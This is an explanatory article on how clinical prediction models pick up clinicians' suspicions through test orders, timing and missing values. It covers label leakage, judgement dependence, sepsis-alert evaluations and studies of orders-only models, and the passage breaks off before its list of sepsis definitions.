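# How prediction models learn from what experts did in anticipation of an outcome

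## How experts' expectations enter records and prediction models

A clinical prediction model is a statistical program that uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of an outcome such as death, readmission or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Developers build these models from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. Those records describe both the patients' illnesses and what doctors and nurses did about them. Because doctors and nurses act on what they expect to happen, their expectations end up in the data, and a model can score well by learning to detect them. Researchers have studied this mostly in medicine, under names such as label leakage, shortcut learning and informative presence.

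A hypothetical patient is on a surgical ward two days after an operation. Her temperature and blood pressure are unremarkable, but the night nurse, who also looked after her yesterday, thinks she looks unwell because she is quieter and a bit grey. The nurse calls the doctor, who can't find much either but orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the bloodstream. A sepsis model runs on the ward's records every fifteen minutes. The next time it runs, her score goes up because in past records a culture order often came before sepsis. Her measurements haven't changed. The only new information in her record is the order, which reflects the nurse's and doctor's worry, and any alert would go to those same two people.

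The culture order is an anticipatory action, meaning anything an expert does or records because they already expect or suspect the outcome.

### What goes into a model, and how people score it

A health record is the electronic file of a patient's measurements, test orders, treatments, notes and billing codes. Staff type in part of it and devices send the rest. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how hospitals use these records for daily care, national benchmarking and getting paid. Engineers copy the records from the hospital's databases into tables, and researchers turn the tables into examples. Each example pairs inputs (what the record held at a given moment) with a label (whether the outcome followed). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its probabilities are as close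 as possible to the labels. Once in use, the model runs on a schedule or when an event, such as a new laboratory result, triggers it. The prediction time is the moment when someone asks the model for an estimate, and only information visible by then may count.

Several measures describe how well this works, and a numerical example makes them easier to follow. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 500 develop sepsis. Doctors order cultures for 400 of those 500 and for 950 of the other 9,500. A crude model, whose only input is whether a culture order exists, alerts whenever one does.

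Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome for whom it alerts, is 400 out of 500, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome for whom it does not alert, is 8,550 out of 9,500, or 90%. Its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are followed by the outcome, is 400 out of 1,350, or about 30%.

Papers usually report the AUROC first. This is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If we draw one patient of each kind from the invented hospital, the probability that only the septic patient has an order is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, and the model then ranks the pair correctly. The probability that only the other patient has an order is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, and the model then ranks the pair incorrectly. In the remaining 0.26 of draws, both patients have the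 same score, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. For a yes-or-no input, this is the average of sensitivity and specificity, (0.80 + 0.90)/2.

A model that predicts an outcome only from doctors' orders can have an AUROC of 0.85 once the orders are placed. Before any orders are placed, every patient has the same input and gets the same score, so every pair is tied and the AUROC is 0.5. The patients, model and outcomes are the same in both cases, so the model's ability to rank patients comes entirely from the doctors' decisions about what to order.

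Real models have other inputs, so their performance need not fall to 0.5, the level of chance, but sometimes it does. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which an early version of the widely used Epic sepsis model did no better than chance once the evaluators excluded predictions made after the first evidence of treatment planning.

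AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare the outcome is. *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification* used a cohort in which 0.31% of people had the event, and it warns that a model can discriminate well at that rate and still have low positive predictive value. If the culture model kept its 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in such a population, its AUROC would still be 0.85, but only about 2.4% of its alerts would be correct.

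### From a worry to a column of data

A table of laboratory values doesn't show all the steps between a patient's body and a model's input. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes these steps as a loop. When the patient's physiology reaches a state that calls for investigation, the clinician investigates and revises a belief about what may happen. That belief guides what the clinician does or leaves undone, the action changes the physiology, and the loop repeats. The record captures traces of several points in the loop, some more reliably than others.

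Records capture experts' beliefs least well. Albu and colleagues remark that nurses and clinicians may know slightly more than the system holds, from talking to patients or knowing how the hospital works. Research on nurses' worry suggests that this slight extra knowledge can matter. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on two medical and two surgical units to rate each patient's potential for deterioration on a five-point scale at the start of the shift, and again whenever they noticed a change. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, with 169 outcome events, the ratings predicted deterioration within 24 hours.

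A systematic review, *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, collected 37 signs that set off such worry. They range from ordinary physiology, like a change in breathing, to the look in a patient's eyes, and one category is knowing without being able to give a reason. Seven of the studies it covered reported worry before the vital signs got worse. This is evidence that worry can come early, but not that it is usually right, because it doesn't show how often nurses worry about patients who then do fine. According to *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025), early warning tools often include nurse worry as a ground for escalating care when the other markers show no deterioration.

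Few hospitals have a field where nurses record their worry every shift, but the record does include what people did because they were worried. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, a framework that came out of work on an early warning score, uses nurses' recorded behaviour as a stand-in for their expertise and concern.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues use the term "clinician-initiated data" for entries like these, which result from a clinician's decision. Examples are non-routine test orders, prescriptions, referrals and diagnoses. Test results don't count, because they reflect the patient's condition, and routine orders don't count, because nobody made a decision about that particular patient. One blood test can therefore add both a decision and a measurement to the record, and one can indicate high risk while the other indicates low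 risk. If a doctor orders a test for a suspected dangerous condition and the result is normal, the doctor may rule the condition out, but a model that relies on the order can keep predicting high risk until the doctor's next steps reach the record. If the doctor then investigates why the score is high, those investigations add clinician-initiated data of a kind that the training records did not contain.

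Measurements also reflect some of what experts expect. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) point out in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that staff take many measurements because they suspect the value is abnormal, so recorded values differ systematically from those nobody measured. This is usually called informative presence, meaning that the existence of a measurement gives information about the patient, whatever its value. Deleting test orders from a dataset therefore does not remove the judgement behind them, because a lactate value can appear only where somebody wanted to know it.

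### The same action can raise or lower predicted risk

So far the action has only marked danger. It may also remove it, and then the record points the other way.

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical measurements, but staff are worried about 200 of them. Without extra care, 30% of those 200 would have a cardiac arrest, compared with 5% of the other 800. The staff move the 200 to intensive care. If that halves their risk, 15% of them have an arrest, and transfer is associated in the data with three times the risk of the other patients. If intensive care instead prevents nine in ten arrests, only 3% of them have one, and transfer looks protective. A model trained on records from this second case will give lower risk scores to the patients the staff were worried about.

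If the patients the staff act on have an untreated risk r₁, the rest have a risk r₀, and the action prevents a share e of bad outcomes, then the recorded risk after the action is (1 − e)r₁. A model trained on these records predicts a lower risk for the treated patients than for the rest whenever e is greater than 1 − r₀/r₁. When r₁ is 30% and r₀ is 5%, this threshold is about 83%. The effect tends to surprise people because it requires very good care for very sick patients. In the textbook case, a pneumonia model from the 1990s, asthma appeared to lower the risk of death because patients with asthma went straight to intensive care.

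Neither number is wrong as a forecast of what will happen to such patients if the hospital carries on as usual. The mistake lies in reading it as the danger the patient would be in without the care. Yang and colleagues put the point in a formula in their appendix:

P(Y=1 | U) = Σ_d P(Y(d)=1 | U, D=d) × P(D=d | U)

U stands for the model's inputs, D for the treatment the patient actually received, and Y(d) for the outcome the patient would have under treatment d. A model trained on records learns the left-hand side, which averages over whatever treatments doctors gave to patients like this one. Someone deciding whether to send a patient home instead needs the risk under one particular treatment d, P(Y(d)=1 | U). To estimate that risk from records, a researcher needs extra assumptions, typically that among patients with the same inputs, those who received d were comparable to those who did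 not. Anticipatory action threatens that assumption because the nurse and doctor treated the patients differently in response to a difference they saw, which may appear nowhere in U.

### Why training rewards the order

Let Y be the outcome, A an action, and X everything else the model receives from the record. The action adds information about the outcome if, for some patients,

P(Y | X, A) ≠ P(Y | X).

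The invented hospital has no X. Before the order is known, every patient has a 5% probability of sepsis. Once it is known, the probability is 29.6% for patients with an order and 1.2% for patients without one.

Training is a search for lower prediction error. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0). The best anyone can do without the order is to predict 5% for all 10,000 patients, for a Brier score of 0.0475. Using the order brings it down to 0.0380, a fifth lower. Yang and colleagues give the general result: the saving equals the average squared distance between the two predictions,

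E[(P(Y=1 | X, A) − P(Y=1 | X))²].

Because a square is never negative, knowing about an action that shifts the probability for an appreciable share of patients lowers the best attainable error, regardless of where the information came from. There is a matching proof for logarithmic loss, another common measure. It follows that if a model's error exceeds the best attainable by less than the reduction the action provides, the model must be using the action. These results concern the best possible predictors, and a particular training run may fall short of them. But developers try to get close, and the closer they get, the less room there is for a model that ignores the doctors' orders.

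How much an order gives away depends on two things, which the same appendix separates. Let b₁ and b₀ be the probabilities that the clinician is concerned about a patient who does and does not have the outcome ahead. Let q₁ and q₀ be the probabilities of an order when the clinician is concerned and when not. If the order carries no news except the concern behind it, then among patients with the same X

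P(A=1 | Y=1) − P(A=1 | Y=0) = (q₁ − q₀)(b₁ − b₀).

In the invented hospital, the left side is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. It drops to zero if the hospital cultures everybody by protocol, because then q₁ equals q₀, or if the clinicians' concern is no better than guessing, because then b₁ equals b₀. Orders are most informative where staff are perceptive and free to act on their concern, so a model that uses orders will appear to perform best in the hospitals with the least need for it.

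Yang and colleagues work this out for two groups of clinicians, using constructed numbers that are not estimates from any real hospital. Half of all patients have the condition. Clinicians' concern is correct 90% of the time in one group and 60% in the other, and every concern leads to an order. A model trained on equal numbers of cases from both groups learns to predict a 75% chance of the condition whenever it finds an order. It is right 90% of the time for the first group's patients but only 60% for the second's, where its Brier score of 0.2625 is worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% for everyone. Both groups place orders equally often, so a hospital that monitored only how often clinicians place orders would not notice the difference. The example shows that a model can fail in a new place even when the disease, the patients and the number of orders are the same.

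The appendix also proves that, if the order conveys only the clinician's concern, the model's output adds no information about the outcome for someone who already knows X and the clinician's belief, however high the AUROC.

A model's warning time can also look good when the model only repeats what a clinician already knew. Suppose that at one o'clock a clinician identifies every patient who will have a complication, and only those patients, and orders a test for each of them. At two o'clock the model processes the orders and issues alerts for the same patients. The complications occur d hours later. The AUROC is 1 and the warning time is d hours, however large d is, but the alerts came an hour after the clinician knew. A study that reports only the warning time before the event will not show that delay.

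Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts well in the training data but not in the conditions where the model is meant to work. Lasko and colleagues object to blaming the algorithm, because it cannot tell patterns of disease from patterns of hospital routine and uses whatever predicts the outcome. Human experts do the same. A radiologist wants to know who ordered a film and why, which suggests that a model should not have to discard that information.

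Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues accept that it can be useful to quantify a risk the clinician already suspects, and Yang and colleagues accept the same about organising or passing on existing judgement. For example, a hospital can use a score to alert an intensive care team on another floor to the night nurse's worry. Problems arise when the hospital shows the score to the same nurse as if it were a second opinion, or buys the model to find patients nobody is worried about yet.

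### Temporal leakage and judgement dependence

Leakage is the general term for a model receiving information it should not have. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) gave an early formal treatment, prompted partly by data-mining competitions in which leakage had caused controversy. It defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". The definition depends on what counts as legitimate, and most later practitioners have decided this by time, allowing a model to use information from before the prediction but not after it.

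Breaking that rule causes temporal leakage, which means the model uses information that did not yet exist, or was not yet visible, at prediction time. For example, *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* explains that hospitals finalise diagnosis codes only after discharge, so a model that uses them to predict death during the same stay relies on codes that were not final at prediction time.

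The culture order, by contrast, was in the record with a correct timestamp when the model ran. A model that relies on such an order has judgement dependence, meaning that its accuracy depends on inputs that exist only because an expert already suspected the outcome. Yang and colleagues place this among four problems that people often confuse.

| What happens | Example | Can a timestamp check find it? | What Yang and colleagues ask for |
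|---|---|---|---|
| Later information enters an earlier prediction | Discharge codes, notes written afterwards, results not yet reported | Yes | Freeze the record as it stood at prediction time |
| Existing judgement enters the inputs through actions | Unplanned lactate test, imaging, consultation | No | Trace where inputs come from; measure accuracy before clinicians showed suspicion |
| Judgement shapes the label | First antibiotic taken as the time of onset | No | State what the endpoint means and how staff confirm it |
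| Treatment changes the outcome | Deaths after early antibiotics | No | Present the prediction as one under the care actually given; use causal designs for treatment effects |

Experts' expectations can also enter a model through its labels, which is easy to overlook because attention goes to the inputs. If a study dates sepsis from the first antibiotic, the model is partly predicting a doctor's decision, but it is scored as if it had predicted the disease. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a review of work on one children's dataset, recommends repeating the analysis with a definition of sepsis that leaves out antibiotics, to see whether the model still performs as well.

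To measure a model's accuracy before clinicians showed suspicion, researchers use a recognition proxy, a recorded event such as the first culture or antibiotic order that they take to mark when clinicians suspected the condition. A nurse may be worried before a doctor orders anything, so a model that alerts before the order may still alert after the nurse became concerned. For models said to recognise a change before clinicians do, Yang and colleagues add three tests that compare the alerts with an independent assessment of when the change became recognisable.

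Researchers define leakage differently. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, counts any input that stands in for the outcome as a possible leak. One of its examples is a study that predicted hypertension from inputs that included drugs for hypertension. The prescription may well have come before the recorded diagnosis, in which case a timestamp check would pass it, but a doctor who prescribes the drug has usually made the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues would call this judgement dependence and reserve "leakage" for problems of timing. The label matters less than whether the measured accuracy misleads people about how well the model would perform in its intended use, as it plainly does here.

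### Why a ban on future information is not enough

Data scientists call the ban the "no time machine" rule. Davis and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, argue that it is too coarse for clinical models and ask developers to also consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions. They also allow that some label leakage is appropriate, which makes sense only if whether leakage is acceptable depends on how the model is used.

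Cadence ordinarily means when and how often a model runs. *A case study on deep learning label leakage* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows what can go wrong with it, using a children's sepsis model at Duke University Hospital. The team trained the model on 17,491 hospital encounters to predict sepsis within six hours. It reached an AUROC of 0.936 on held-out data and 0.937 on patients from a later period. The team then ran it every 15 minutes on live records in a silent trial, with the alerts hidden from bedside staff. They expected about 2 alarms a day and got about 30, including one for almost every patient in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

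The cause was that the team had ended the records of children with sepsis at the moment they met the definition, which shortened the average record from 459.6 hours to 39.6. Records for children without sepsis covered the whole stay, 77.3 hours on average. The team padded shorter records with zeros, and a rescaling step inside the network made the amount of padding usable as a signal. The model therefore learned to associate short records with sepsis, but on a live ward every new patient has a short record. Without the rescaling step, the AUROC on the old data was 0.782. Testing on later patients had not exposed the fault because the team had cut those records in the same way and fed them in whole.

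The prediction time there depended on the outcome, and no clinician's hunch was involved. The choice of prediction time can matter even without a programming error. *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction* (Sherman and colleagues, 2018) compared ways of choosing it. For a task involving blood potassium levels, the AUROC was 0.829 with one method and 0.740 with another, on test sets that mimicked real use.

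Perspective can be read as the question of who knows what at the moment of prediction. Lasko and colleagues give the example of fever and a racing heart, which may appear before anyone formally labels the patient septic and yet make the diagnosis obvious to anyone at the bedside. Both signs are physiological and have accurate timestamps, but an alert at that point is of little use. The journal version of *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* gives a starker example, in which a model predicts death at the moment staff disconnect the ventilator, when everyone in the room knows the outcome because the family has decided to withdraw care. Written notes further blur the order of events because they may reflect a decision before anyone formally carries it out, as *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal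 Leakage Constraints* (2026) observes.

Applicability, again in the ordinary sense, concerns the patients and decisions for which the estimate is useful. The culture model from the invented hospital could reasonably help a doctor decide which of the 1,350 patients already under investigation to see first, if it had another input to tell them apart. For the remaining 8,650, it is worse than having no model, because it gives the 100 patients with sepsis whom no doctor suspected a risk of 1.2%, well below the overall rate of 5%.

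## Predicting outcomes from doctors' orders alone

Unlike the invented hospital, which had only one kind of order, real hospitals record hundreds of kinds, along with the time of each order. Researchers have measured how well models can predict outcomes from these records without any test results.

The time of an order, and whether it repeats an earlier one, can add to the information in the decision to test. A doctor who orders a blood count at four in the morning may have seen something that couldn't wait for the ward round, and one who repeats yesterday's test may expect the result to have changed. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia, using the grade of physical health that anaesthetists assign. Patients in class 4, who have life-threatening disease, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the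 healthy patients in class 1, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders.

### The hour of a blood test and survival three years later

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, separated the fact that a test was ordered from its result for 272 kinds of laboratory test. They studied 669,452 patients who had at least one encounter with two large Boston hospitals in the year to 27 July 2006. The outcome was whether the record listed the patient as alive in July 2009, three years after that period ended. The data contained no dates of death, so they could not model how long patients lived.

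For each patient and each kind of test, they picked one order at random from that year, which gave 8,867,400 observations. They fitted simple models for one kind of test at a time, always including age, sex and race. Some models also used the test result and any flag marking it as high or low, while others used the hour and weekday of the order instead. For patients who had had the same test before, the team also compared models that used the results of both tests with models that used the timing of both, including the hours between them.

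For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), whether a doctor had ordered the test was statistically significantly associated with survival, regardless of the result. Patients with an order were more likely to die for 211 of these tests, and blood gas tests had some of the strongest associations. Patients with an order were less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen tests that doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

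The white blood cell count illustrates how timing can outweigh a result. Infection can push the count up, and bone marrow failure can push it down. About a third of the patients had a count that year, and 92.9% of them survived, against 95.0% of the whole cohort. After adjustment for age, sex and race, their odds of death were 1.45 times those of patients without one. The result mattered too, as 94.3% of patients with a normal count survived, against 86.7% with a low count and 87.9% with a high one. But a normal count at an unusual time could go with worse survival than an abnormal count at an ordinary time:

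| Normal count | Survived | Abnormal count | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered at 4 am | 85.4% | Ordered at 4 pm | 93.0% (low), 91.4% (high) |
| Ordered on a Sunday | 87.8% | Ordered on a Wednesday | 87.4% (low), 88.8% (high) |
| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% (low), 95.3% (high) |

The paper's best-known figure is that timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of 174 tests (68%). It comes from the analysis of paired tests and excludes 36 tests for which neither timing nor result improved on age, sex and race. Timing had no such lead when the models used a single test. In Agniel and colleagues' fuller table, the best single predictor for those models was the result for 106 of 248 tests and the hour for 104. With pairs, the best predictor was the interval between tests for 76 of 210, the result for 56 and the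 hour for 47. Much of the advantage of timing therefore came from knowing how soon somebody had repeated the test.

For 127 of the 210 paired tests, the best model used both timing and results, so combining them usually improved on using either alone. In a separate analysis, timing predicted readmission within 30 days better than results did for 56 of 70 tests.

Timing predicted outcomes better than results did for creatinine, sodium, potassium and glucose, which are among the most common blood tests. Results were the better predictor for lactate, albumin and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A troponin order usually means that a doctor suspects a heart attack. These models compared only patients who had the test, so nearly everyone in the troponin comparison was already suspected of having one, and the test result distinguished these patients from one another.

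A test ordered at 4 am doesn't necessarily mean that a doctor was worried. Early-morning tests were much more common among inpatients, and a ward that draws everyone's blood before the morning round would produce a similar pattern. Adjusting for the clinical setting explained some of the link between the hour of a test and survival, but not all of it. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day. The study compared each kind of test result only with the timing of that test, so it doesn't show whether a patient's whole physiology predicts survival better or worse than everything the staff did. Agniel and colleagues kept the models simple so that they could compare the two kinds of information, and they said that a model built to predict survival from such data might work only at those two hospitals.

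### Forty-three million hospital bills

A much larger study used everything that staff did on a patient's first day. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues obtained itemised charges for 42,896,026 admissions of more than one day at 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. In their example, a heart-attack patient's first day includes an electrocardiogram, troponin tests, blood cultures, aspirin, heparin and a bed with heart monitoring. The data contained no test results, vital signs or notes.

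They trained models on three sets of inputs. The smallest contained demographic details such as age, gender, race and type of insurance. The second added information known at admission, including whether the case was an emergency, where the patient came from and the admitting doctor's specialty. The largest added every charge up to the end of the first calendar day. For this set they used a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence item by item, and gave it up to 100 charges per patient.

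The researchers compared the results with those of models that Rajkomar and colleagues published in 2018, which were built from full records that included notes, vital signs and laboratory results. *Behind the paper*, the research team's account of the study, reports that the orders-only models used about 120 items per admission, while the 2018 models used 217,000 per patient.

| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, full records | Pairs ranked wrongly |
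|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 | 11% against 5% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 | 29% against 23% |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 | 18% against 14% |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues concluded that models with similar accuracy may be "looking over clinician's shoulders". They argued that a model should beat these figures before anyone claims that it can guide individual decisions. (Running an orders-only model as a check on other models is a method in its own right, which a later section covers.)

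They also trained a model only on heart-attack patients, from hospitals with at least 100 such cases between 2013 and 2017, and compared it with the general model on heart-attack admissions in 2018. The specialised model did better, although it had far less training data. They attribute this to the same action meaning different things in different patients. A troponin test in an unselected patient suggests that a doctor suspects a heart attack, but among heart-attack patients the test is standard care, and only departures from standard care are informative.

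This is only weak evidence that charges reflect a doctor's diagnosis. A model trained only on vital signs might also gain from specialising, since a heart rate of 110 means different things in a heart-attack patient and a woman in labour, but the experiment did not include such a model for comparison. The team identified the heart-attack patients by a billing category that hospitals assign after discharge, so a hospital could not use it on the first day to decide which model to run. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call identifying such groups in advance a key challenge.

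### What similar accuracy does and does not prove

The gap between the two sets of models is larger than it looks. For death, the charges model ranked 11% of pairs wrongly, while the full-record model made less than half as many errors, at 5%.

But that gap is hard to interpret because the two sets of models were tested on different patients. Some differences favoured the full-record models. Their developers tuned them to two hospitals and gave them a full 24 hours of data, whereas the charges models had only half an hour of charges for a patient who arrived at 11.30 pm. Other differences could have helped the charges models, which had nearly 200 times as many admissions as the benchmark had patients. The mix of patients also matters, because it is easier to rank patients by risk when many are at very low risk than when all are seriously ill.

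Some charges reflect how ill the patient already is rather than what a doctor suspects, such as a charge for a ventilator, and many others are routine. *Criteria for Routine Laboratory Blood Tests in Patients Hospitalized in Cardiology Departments* examined 18,061 tests on 471 patients and found that 79.9% didn't meet its criteria for when a test was needed. Staff often ordered tests in fixed panels. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues exclude routine orders from their definition of clinician-initiated data, but the bills include them, and the team acknowledges that it can't tell which charges came from expertise. They take the models' accuracy as evidence that the models can distinguish those charges from the rest, but a model could also be accurate if it had learned only how ill patients were.

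Some of the accuracy comes from information other than the charges. According to the paper, models with only demographic and admission details captured most of the signal that the full-record models did. Some of those details, such as whether someone was admitted as an emergency, reflect professional judgement, but others, such as age, don't.

Even a perfectly matched comparison would leave a logical gap. Let Y be the outcome, A the actions in the record and V the measured values. Write I(Y; A) for the information that A gives about Y, meaning how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The information in the full record can then be split in two ways:

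I(Y; A, V) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; V | A) = I(Y; V) + I(Y; A | V)

If an orders-only model does nearly as well as a full-record model, then I(Y; V | A) is probably small, meaning the values add little once the actions are known. An orders-only experiment doesn't measure I(Y; A | V), which is what the actions add once the values are known, so it doesn't show whether a full-record model would predict less well without the actions.

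Suppose doctors ordered a lactate test whenever blood pressure fell below a fixed threshold, and never otherwise. The orders would then predict death as well as knowing whether the pressure was below the threshold, and a model given both could use either. Real orders partly follow measurements too. *Feature importance analysis for patient management decisions* (2026) found that earlier laboratory results and the time since the last test were the best predictors of the next laboratory order.

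Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues showed that a model with no physiological measurements can come fairly close to the AUROC of a model trained on full records, so a high AUROC on full records is not evidence that a model has learned physiology. Yang and colleagues cite the study to support a similarly limited claim, that care-team activity carries substantial predictive information. They also warn that removing some inputs and retraining once can't establish how much clinical judgement contributed. Because the figures depend on the patients, 0.89 is not a minimum that every mortality model should have to exceed. A hospital would need to train an orders-only model on its own patients to find the right comparison.

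### Orders and values compared in the same patients

*Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* (Shi, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions from measurement patterns with predictions from the measured values, which the billing data did not allow. The study used the records of 23,426 adults in intensive care at one Boston hospital to predict death in the next 12 hours. One model received only the measurement patterns, meaning how often staff recorded each vital sign or laboratory test and how many hours passed without a recorded vital sign. Another received the values and the patients' baseline characteristics, and a third received all of this information.

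The AUROC was 0.76 with patterns alone, 0.85 with values and 0.86 with both. The patterns predicted well on their own but added almost nothing to the values, which suggests that I(Y; A | V) was small for these patients.

That result may not generalise, for two reasons. Every patient in the study had an arterial line, which measures blood pressure continuously, so the data captured their physiology in unusual detail. On an ordinary ward, where staff take a few sets of observations a day, they may know much more than the measurements show. The values model also had some information about measurement patterns, because the researchers filled each gap with the median, and a flexible model can learn to recognise a recurring value.

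The same study found that, after adjustment for severity and other characteristics, White patients had an average of 11.70 temperature measurements in their first 24 hours, and Black patients had 9.65. A model that learns to associate close monitoring with danger could underestimate the risk of patients whom staff monitor less closely for reasons other than their condition.

The strongest recent evidence that models don't mainly rely on doctors' ordering behaviour comes from cancer care. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 2.8 million results from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer at a Munich hospital to predict which of 162 complications would newly appear in the record within two years. They used only 39 routine tests and filled in every missing value,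 so the inputs didn't show which tests doctors had ordered on a given day. The model could still use the number and spacing of the days with tests.

The full model had an average AUROC of 0.734. A model that received only counts of tests and the time they spanned reached 0.649, nearly two-thirds of the way from chance to the full model. Even so, the full model appears to have depended heavily on the test values. When the researchers shuffled which test was which, leaving the overall amount of testing unchanged, the AUROC fell to 0.57, further than it should have if the model relied mostly on the amount of testing. The shuffle is an imprecise measure of this dependence, because scrambled values can mislead a model as well as deprive it of information.

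Lübberstedt and colleagues also argue that standard panels make a test order weaker evidence of what the doctor suspected. A doctor who orders a metabolic panel gets a sodium result even without suspecting a sodium problem.

These studies suggest that orders matter much more in some settings than in others. Orders probably matter most where measurements are sparse and staff choose tests for each patient, and least where monitoring is continuous or every patient gets the same panel. Sepsis prediction is a harder case, since staff place the relevant orders because they suspect sepsis.

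### Missing values as inputs

When staff don't order a test, its result is missing from the record. Many statistical methods assume that values are missing at random once the other variables are taken into account. This assumption often fails in hospital records, because whether a value is missing can depend on what the value would have been.

Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, reviewed 36 articles on prediction methods that use this information. They use "informative presence" only for whether a measurement exists, and "informative observation" for the timing and frequency of repeated measurements. In 24 of the articles, the method added an input that describes the measuring itself, such as a count of tests or a yes-or-no variable for whether a value exists (a "missing indicator").

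With a missing indicator, a simple model for risk looks like this:

log-odds of the outcome = β₀ + β₁X + β₂Z + γR

X is a test result, say bilirubin, and Z is something known for everyone, such as age. R is 1 if staff measured bilirubin and 0 if they didn't. When they didn't, the developer fills in X with a stand-in such as the average. Suppose γ, the coefficient on R, is 1.1. Then a patient whose measured bilirubin was exactly average has three times the predicted odds of the outcome (e^1.1 ≈ 3) of an otherwise identical patient whom staff didn't test. The two patients have the same X and Z, so the difference comes entirely from the decision to test.

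Other methods fit a separate model for each combination of available measurements. This avoids filling in missing values, but if any of ten tests can be missing, there are up to 1,024 combinations. More elaborate methods treat a patient's condition as a hidden state and estimate it partly from how often staff take measurements.

A model can learn from which values are missing even if nobody adds an indicator. Several popular tree-based methods accept gaps directly and can send patients with a missing value down a separate branch. Filling the gaps with a constant doesn't reliably hide them either, for the same reason as with Shi and colleagues' medians. Filling them with a "normal" value can be misleading, as with the unmeasured blood urea in the pneumonia data, discussed later.

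Missing data can be informative even when no doctor decides what to measure. Kavaklı and Tek (2026), in *ITU-DESC*, built a dementia risk score from UK Biobank, a research study of about 500,000 volunteers. Missing values in the score's predictors were associated with later dementia. Informative presence is therefore broader than judgement dependence, because a missing value may reflect the participant's health or the study's procedures rather than an expert's suspicion.

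Kavaklı and Tek didn't want the score to rely on such patterns, which might not exist outside the study. They filled each gap with a value drawn at random from other participants' recorded values for the same variable, so that no single number marked the missing data. The score had an AUROC of 0.853 on 50,041 people held out from training. Random filling ignores everything else known about the person, so it weakens real relationships between variables. It also may not hide the gaps completely, because a flexible model could in principle detect that a filled-in value doesn't fit the person's other measurements.

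Other researchers make the opposite choice. *MILM* (2026) gives a language model a list of a hospital patient's tests and notes, with some of the contents withheld, and instructs it to predict death from their timing and type as well as the available values. Sisk and colleagues also favour using this information for prediction, which they see as an opportunity to improve performance. They distinguish prediction from research on causes, where irregular measurement can bias the estimated effects.

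The main reservation about missing indicators, which mark whether a value was recorded, is that measuring habits change. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections from central lines, gives the example of a hospital that starts requiring nurses to tick a box for routine checks as part of their performance evaluations. An empty box might be informative about the patient before the change but not after it. The three methods compared in the study performed about equally well with or without missing indicators, so the indicators added little accuracy to offset this risk.

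Introducing a model can change what staff measure. If doctors test a patient more often because the score is high, and frequent testing raises the score, the score will rise again. Sisk and colleagues also point out that staff are far more likely to measure a model's variables once it is in use. In the bilirubin example, if the hospital began testing everyone, R would become 1 for every patient. The predicted odds for a previously untested patient with an average result would then triple, even though the patient was no sicker.

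## Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor's own suspicion

Researchers have examined judgement dependence most closely in the two versions of the sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplies record software to more than half of US hospitals. At the University of Michigan, the first version could not identify septic patients before doctors began to act. The second does much better, although the size of the improvement depends on how researchers define sepsis and which patients they count.

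### Why patients meet the formal criteria late

Sepsis develops when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). The main treatments are antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality.

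The early signs of sepsis are vague. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor who worked on Kamran and colleagues' study, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that it can be hard to tell which patients arriving with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care. Doctors therefore often start treatment on suspicion, and US quality rules encourage hospitals to treat early.

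Suspicion leaves no reliable timestamp, so researchers date sepsis with rules that a computer can apply to the record. Three are common in the United States:

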